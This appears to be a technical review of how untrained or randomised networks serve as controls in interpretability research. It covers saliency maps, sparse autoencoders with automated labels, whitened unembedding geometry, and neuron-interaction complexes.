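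Methods that multiply the gradient by the input produced maps that still looked right after randomisation, but the signs were scrambled. Suppose 80 percent of an image's pixels are zero and the rest are equally bright, and we multiply the image by two independent sets of random gradients. The two maps have a rank correlation of 0.98 if we ignore signs, because they are zero at the same pixels, but the correlation averages zero if we keep the signs.

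The choice of test images also matters, because if a picture contains only one object, a map of its edges and a map of the evidence for its label highlight the same place. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. With these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation's earlier failure was therefore partly due to the test images.

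A method can also pass this test without helping anyone understand the model. For example, the gradient of a linear model w·x with respect to x is w, so replacing w changes the map.

### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a separate network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce a model's activation vector x as

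x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

The encoder computes the numbers z from x, and the decoder holds the directions d and the constant b. The hidden units, called latents, far outnumber the coordinates of x, but only a few are active at once.

There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each one from texts that strongly activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active. The automated interpretability score measures how good these predictions are, often as an AUROC, where guessing gives 50 percent.

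Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on the language model having been trained. They used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
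| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Noise control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

The fourth version also keeps the trained unembedding. For each version, they trained autoencoders at several depths on 100 million tokens of text, so the autoencoder is trained even when the language model is random. They then scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

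At every model size, the scores for trained and random transformers were much closer to each other than to the noise control's scores. Measures of how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations showed broadly the same pattern. Another standard measure, the effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions, is not useful for comparing the two because a random transformer predicts text badly with or without the autoencoder.

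Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished trained transformers from random ones. For each latent, they computed the share pᵢ of its total activation that fell on each token i in the vocabulary, then the entropy of these shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 for a latent active on a single token and 3 for one spread evenly over eight tokens. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained transformers but stayed low in random ones.

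High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because the noise control's latents had high entropy throughout but poor labels. In the random transformers, labels generally got worse as a latent's activity spread over more tokens. Only the trained transformer had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that the method gives limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The revision, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, states that autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models, and that the problem is relying on average scores. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the entropy results differ clearly between the models.

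### Why random transformers get good labels

The main reply to this work is that random transformers mostly yield latents for single tokens, which are the easiest kind to label. Heap and colleagues' examples support this. In a model with trained embeddings and otherwise random weights, one latent was active on the fragment "lat" in a Los Angeles Times web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. A latent in a step-0 model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. By contrast, a latent in the trained model was active in phrases about economic development.

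Single-token latents can appear even when the language model is untrained, because a token has the same embedding every time it occurs and skip connections carry that embedding to later layers. Random embeddings are nearly orthogonal, so a latent pointing along one token's embedding can easily separate that token from the others. In the noise control, a token no longer has the same embedding at each occurrence.

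A 2023 experiment gave a similar result. Researchers shuffled the weights of a one-layer language model and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. Many latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers could not describe them sensibly. The trained model had latents for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

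Trained models have single-token latents too. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million latents from five models, finds them concentrated in the earliest layer. Comparing trained and random transformers is therefore more informative in later layers.

The reply explains the high scores but does not make the average score a good test of an autoencoder. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Heap and colleagues also trained very small autoencoders, in which the number of latents was only twice the model's width and four were active at a time. These were clearly worse than the standard autoencoders at reproducing the activations but got similar interpretability scores.

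### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the control by keeping the language model trained and freezing part of the autoencoder at random values. Freezing the encoder gives nearly a case of claim B, a trained readout on random features, except that training still sets the latents' thresholds. When the decoder is frozen instead, its random directions stay fixed and the encoder learns when to use them.

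| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

These results are for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. The first row comes from a different type of autoencoder than the other two. Scores for detecting a concept are almost the same with trained and random parts. Guessing would score 0.50, but the test uses labelled examples to pick the best of 73,728 latents, and some of that many will fit a concept by chance. The other two measures favour the trained autoencoder.

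Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless report that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, for example scoring 0.87 on interpretability compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. The closest matches mostly come from a third baseline, in which each decoder direction starts at random and may move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. This restriction is weak, because a direction can turn by 37 degrees and reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a lot, so its high scores are weaker evidence about random directions than those of the fully frozen versions.

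### Geometry that the analysis creates

Some apparent structure comes from the analysis itself. Kiho Park and colleagues studied the unembedding of Gemma-2B, a language model of width 2,048. The unembedding has a vector for every token. They whitened these vectors by subtracting the average and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. They then found that the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that the categories within a concept form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

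Critics ran the same code on other words. The vectors for joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated words also formed simplices, and even a random, untrained unembedding gave the same geometry.

Whitening explains much of this. It turns any triangle into an equilateral one. More generally, if k token vectors are in general position in at least k − 1 dimensions, whitening turns them into the corners of a regular simplex. Each vector then has an inner product of k − 1 with itself and −1 with every other vector, regardless of what the model learned.

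Now represent a concept by the average p of its m token vectors, and let s be the average over any subset of those tokens. Adding up the inner products gives

p·s = p·p = k/m − 1, so p·(s − p) = 0.

The subset could be the mammals, or the animals whose names have an even number of letters. The perpendicularity holds for both.

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make the relation exact. The relation still holds approximately for arbitrary categories, because independent random directions are nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions. Simplices are even easier to produce, since any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle.

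A better test is to check words that weren't used to compute a concept's vector. For example, we can compute an "animal" direction from half of the animal words. If the unembedding represents animals as a group, the vectors for the other half should also point partly along that direction. With random vectors, the other half would have an average projection of about zero.

### Interactions between neurons

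In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) used untrained networks to test a new way of describing how neurons interact. The method builds a directed simplicial complex, which lists the neurons and the groups of neurons that affect one another. An ordered pair enters the list if suppressing the first neuron changes the second. A triple enters if suppressing two neurons together changes a third and the list already contains the pairs within that triple. Larger groups follow the same rule.

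The networks had two hidden layers and classified points by the quadrant of the plane they lie in. The trained networks produced complexes with up to 365 entries, compared with at most 23 for networks that Bleher designed by hand. Some untrained networks had complexes as large as those of the trained ones, so this difference doesn't show that training creates complicated interactions. The table gives the number of entries for the architecture with four neurons in each hidden layer.

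| Quadrant | Trained | Untrained, draw 1 | Untrained, draw 2 | Untrained, draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 48 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 220 | 370 | 419 | 8 |
| 3 | 132 | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| 4 | 38 | 10 | 27 | 58 |

Five of the twelve untrained complexes are larger than the trained one for the same quadrant. In a second architecture, with three neurons in the first hidden layer, all twelve are smaller, though one has 327 entries against the trained complex's 346. Bleher concludes that the size of a complex does not show that training produced its structure. The table compares one trained network with three random draws, so it can't show whether trained networks have larger complexes on average.

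### Choosing a control

A good control preserves everything except what the researchers believe training added. Bleher therefore gave the untrained networks the same inputs as the trained one. Selecting inputs by an untrained network's answers would have picked an arbitrary region of the plane, and the comparison would have mixed the effects of the weights and the inputs.

Fresh starting weights preserve the architecture and show what the network was like before training. But training often makes weights larger, and a method's results may depend on their size alone. Drawing new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones controls for this. In Heap and colleagues' tests, transformers re-randomised this way resembled the trained ones more closely on some measures than transformers with fresh starting weights did.

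Shuffling the entries of each trained matrix preserves even more, because it keeps every individual value, including rare large ones. But a shuffled control can exaggerate the benefit of training, as Ahmed and colleagues found with a speech network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that results depend on the randomisation technique, so running more than one control is worthwhile.

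Randomizing the later layers while keeping the trained embeddings tests what training adds to those layers. However, the embeddings may already group related words, so a method that finds these groups has still found a product of training. Replacing the embeddings with fixed random vectors removes the groups but preserves the identity of each token. Drawing a new random vector at every occurrence removes the identity as well.

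### Weak measure or real structure?

When trained and random networks get the same score, the measure may be too weak to detect what training added, the random network may already contain the structure being measured, or both may be true. The automated labels correctly identify single-token features in random transformers, but the average score doesn't distinguish these from more abstract features. Random transformers can also support real computation, since they succeed at arithmetic when their embeddings are trained.

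Running the analysis on noise, without any network, can help show where a pattern comes from. If the pattern still appears, as it does with whitening, the analysis creates it. If it appears with a random network but not with noise, it probably comes from the inputs or the architecture.

Superposition can survive random weights. If an input is a sparse combination of feature directions, x = Dz, a random linear layer turns it into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z remain active, so we can train an autoencoder to look for the same features after the layer as before it.

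Random nonlinear layers may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated 256-dimensional inputs from 512 features, with about five active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. An autoencoder could reproduce the feature-based inputs with a much sparser code than the noise required. Most of this difference disappeared after both passed through a random two-layer network, which suggests that the network's outputs can be fairly sparse regardless of the input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether structure preserved from the input or structure created by the layers matters more in random transformers.
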